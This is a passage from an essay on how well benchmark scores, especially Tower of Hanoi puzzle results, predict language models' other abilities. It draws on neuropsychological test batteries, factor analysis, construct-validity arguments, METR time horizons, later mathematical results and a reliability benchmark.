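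Miyake and colleagues found that inhibition is closely related to people's performance on the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4 scored within the normal range on a verbal test of inhibition but failed the Tower of London. This is weak evidence because it involves only one model and a different tower task, but it illustrates a problem with applying human norms to models. A percentile is informative about a patient because psychologists know what tends to accompany a low score in people, which they did not know for GPT-4.

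These models are long obsolete. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) reports results for ten newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its battery consists of Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a pattern; the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test; and a spatial working memory test, in which the solver searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already known to be empty. It does not include a tower task.

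On text versions of the tests, the best models matched or exceeded a small group of people. The models did worse with images. On one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images alone and 0.989 with a text description of the same information added. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, getting about 81% correct on pictures and 44% on text, although the two formats used different problems.

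The box search also gives some support to the earlier comparison between human and machine memory. People averaged 0.900 when they had to remember which boxes they had opened and 0.981 when they could see the full history. Models always had the history, yet several scored near zero on the hard image version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the information, while models have trouble using information they already have. The language models that repeated moves in loops on the Tower of Hanoi had a similar problem, since they could see every earlier move.

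Weaker models often erred by naming boxes that did not exist or giving unreadable answers, whereas stronger ones more often reopened boxes they should have ruled out. A low score on this test can therefore predict different problems elsewhere, depending on the model.

### Do benchmark scores share a common factor?

If all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, almost any good test would predict performance on other tests. Factor analysis can check this by looking for a few latent variables that could account for the correlations among many scores.

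Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. Two benchmarks with the typical loading of about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) should correlate at about 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.75. None of the ten was a tower puzzle, so it is unknown whether a tower score would fit the same pattern.

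A common factor also need not be a common ability, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose that two benchmark scores each correlate 0.80 with a model's release date and 0.70 with each other. Among models released at the same time, the expected correlation between the two scores is only

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.17.

People can rely on almost any of these benchmarks to choose between an old model and a new one, but to choose between two new models they need to know what they can learn from a particular score beyond the models' general strength.

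Haznitrama and colleagues also compared their clinical tests with other benchmarks, including some chosen because they seemed to require the same ability. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of models.

| Clinical test | Compared with | Models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the battery | Average of 11 standard benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
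| Raven's matrices, images | ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract visual puzzles | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Box search, hard text version | Questions about a long passage | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Card sorting, hard text version | Switching between tasks | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

The battery's average score predicts general performance well. The evidence for individual tests is much weaker, and two of the three correlations could easily be zero. Raven's matrices come closest to the pattern expected of a specific measure, because the image version correlated strongly with ARC-AGI 2 and hardly at all with the general average (0.09). But with only six models, one unusual result could create or erase that pattern.

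A tower score also comes from a single test, and GPT-5 Pro's collapse on the tower was a poor predictor of its results on the other puzzles Utsho and colleagues used.

### A network of tested relations

A single correlation can arise for many reasons, so Freiesleben wants researchers to set out a network of expected relations before designing benchmarks. In such a network for humans, for example, a reasoning score should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

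The score also has to predict the outcome people want to use it for. Freiesleben gives the example of a company that uses reasoning scores to pick a model for filling in tax forms. The company needs evidence that models with higher scores fill in tax forms better.

Giving the same subject many tests is more practical with models than with people. Psychologists can rarely persuade the same participants to take dozens of tests, but researchers can run the same model on as many benchmarks as they can afford. Few have taken advantage of this. Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of the articles they reviewed gave no evidence of construct validity. They warn that such weaknesses make it hard to compare models or track progress, even though benchmarks guide research and increasingly appear in policy.

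For tower puzzles, a network of predicted correlations could be used to compare the view that scores reflect planning with the view that they mostly reflect long, exact execution. The table gives the correlations expected under each view after controlling for the models' general strength.

| Tower accuracy compared with | If towers measure planning | If towers measure long execution |
|---|---|---|
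| Short, unfamiliar problems that need a deep search | Strong | Weak |
| Adding up a long list of numbers | Weak | Strong |
| Large software tasks with tests the model can run | Moderate | Weak |
| Questions of general knowledge | Weak | Weak |

The first two rows are the most useful because the predictions are opposite. The third is less clear because a software task requires much more than planning.

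If a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark before the theory, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. That is sensible, but it could also protect a bad theory indefinitely. The single factor behind the ten benchmarks is a difficult case, because if reasoning scores correlate with everything, the benchmarks may all be impure, or models' abilities may be less separate than people's.

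Borsboom and colleagues would object that even strong correlations are not enough, because they do not show that reasoning causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations. If puzzle scores lack such correlations with performance elsewhere, the claim that they measure reasoning is doubtful on either view.

### What models did after the collapse

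The tower results can also be compared with models' later performance on other tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon on mostly software tasks. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, around the time of the models in Apple's study. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

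Progress in mathematics was just as fast. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the "complete accuracy collapse" that Apple reported with the gold medals that reasoning models won soon afterwards at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

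Puzzle scores may never have predicted much about other work. A person who knows the rule for moving the smallest disk and makes a move every two seconds can finish an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in under nine minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always failed that puzzle when the best models could complete about half of the METR tasks that take people about an hour. An estimate based on the puzzle would have been far too low about how long a software task a model could manage.

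The main reason may be that mistakes can be corrected in programming and formal proofs. In Apple's test, one illegal move ruined a solution. But a programmer can run the code, see an error and fix it, and the proof checker Lean rejects faulty steps. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong solves an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi only 8% of the time. If a program catches 99% of those errors and the model corrects them, the model succeeds 97% of the time.

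Alternatively, the puzzles may have revealed a real limit that later models and tools removed. Newer models stop partway less often and can carry out many more steps accurately, so part of the improvement must come from the models themselves. But METR's results and the Lean proofs come from systems that can check their work, so we can't tell from them how far the same models would get writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution without help.

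Both explanations are probably partly right, and they affect Apple's conclusions differently. The suggestion of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" was a prediction about this kind of system, and it has held up poorly. Language models trained to reason at length have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. The narrower finding, that early-2025 models could not reliably write out long solutions unaided, is consistent with all the later results.

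Success in mathematics does not establish what a model can do elsewhere either. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. As one warning, she cites a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. Its correct answers did not show what it could do without those cues. A checked proof is correct however the model found it, but whether it predicts success on other tasks depends on the method the model used.

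### Excellent mathematics and unreliable counting

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether strong models are also reliable on simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related versions. They ran each prompt several times on 18 models.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
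| Families solved when success within four attempts was enough | 100% |
| Families with every version right on all four attempts | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could therefore solve every family but made at least one mistake on about one in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The least reliable model got 18.6% of families completely right, although it almost always succeeded within four attempts.

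Mistakes were concentrated in certain families, much like o4-mini's errors in Checker Jumping. A perfect family requires 16 correct answers, so a model with an independent 97% chance on each would get only about 61% of families perfect (0.97^16). The actual average was 85.8%.

Kelly and colleagues' benchmark overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because they kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that would surprise people. The scores therefore measure reliability on tasks with known pitfalls and are not an error rate for everyday use.

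Still, the results show why a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a wrong count of coffee mugs can come from the same generation of models. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard failed attempts, but an automated workflow may need the right answer every time. Similarly, METR's 27 hours is the task length at which models fail half the time. If failures came at a steady rate, a model that met this standard would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

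All-or-nothing scoring on a tower is closer to the stricter measure, so a tower score might predict reliability even if it is a poor guide to the hardest problem a model can solve. The evidence for this is indirect. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the DeepMind benchmark, and a tower puzzle written as text involves no pictures. The benchmark's most similar tasks are eight families that require manipulating symbols strictly by rule. Researchers could check whether models that make fewer errors per move on towers also do better on those families than other models of similar general strength.
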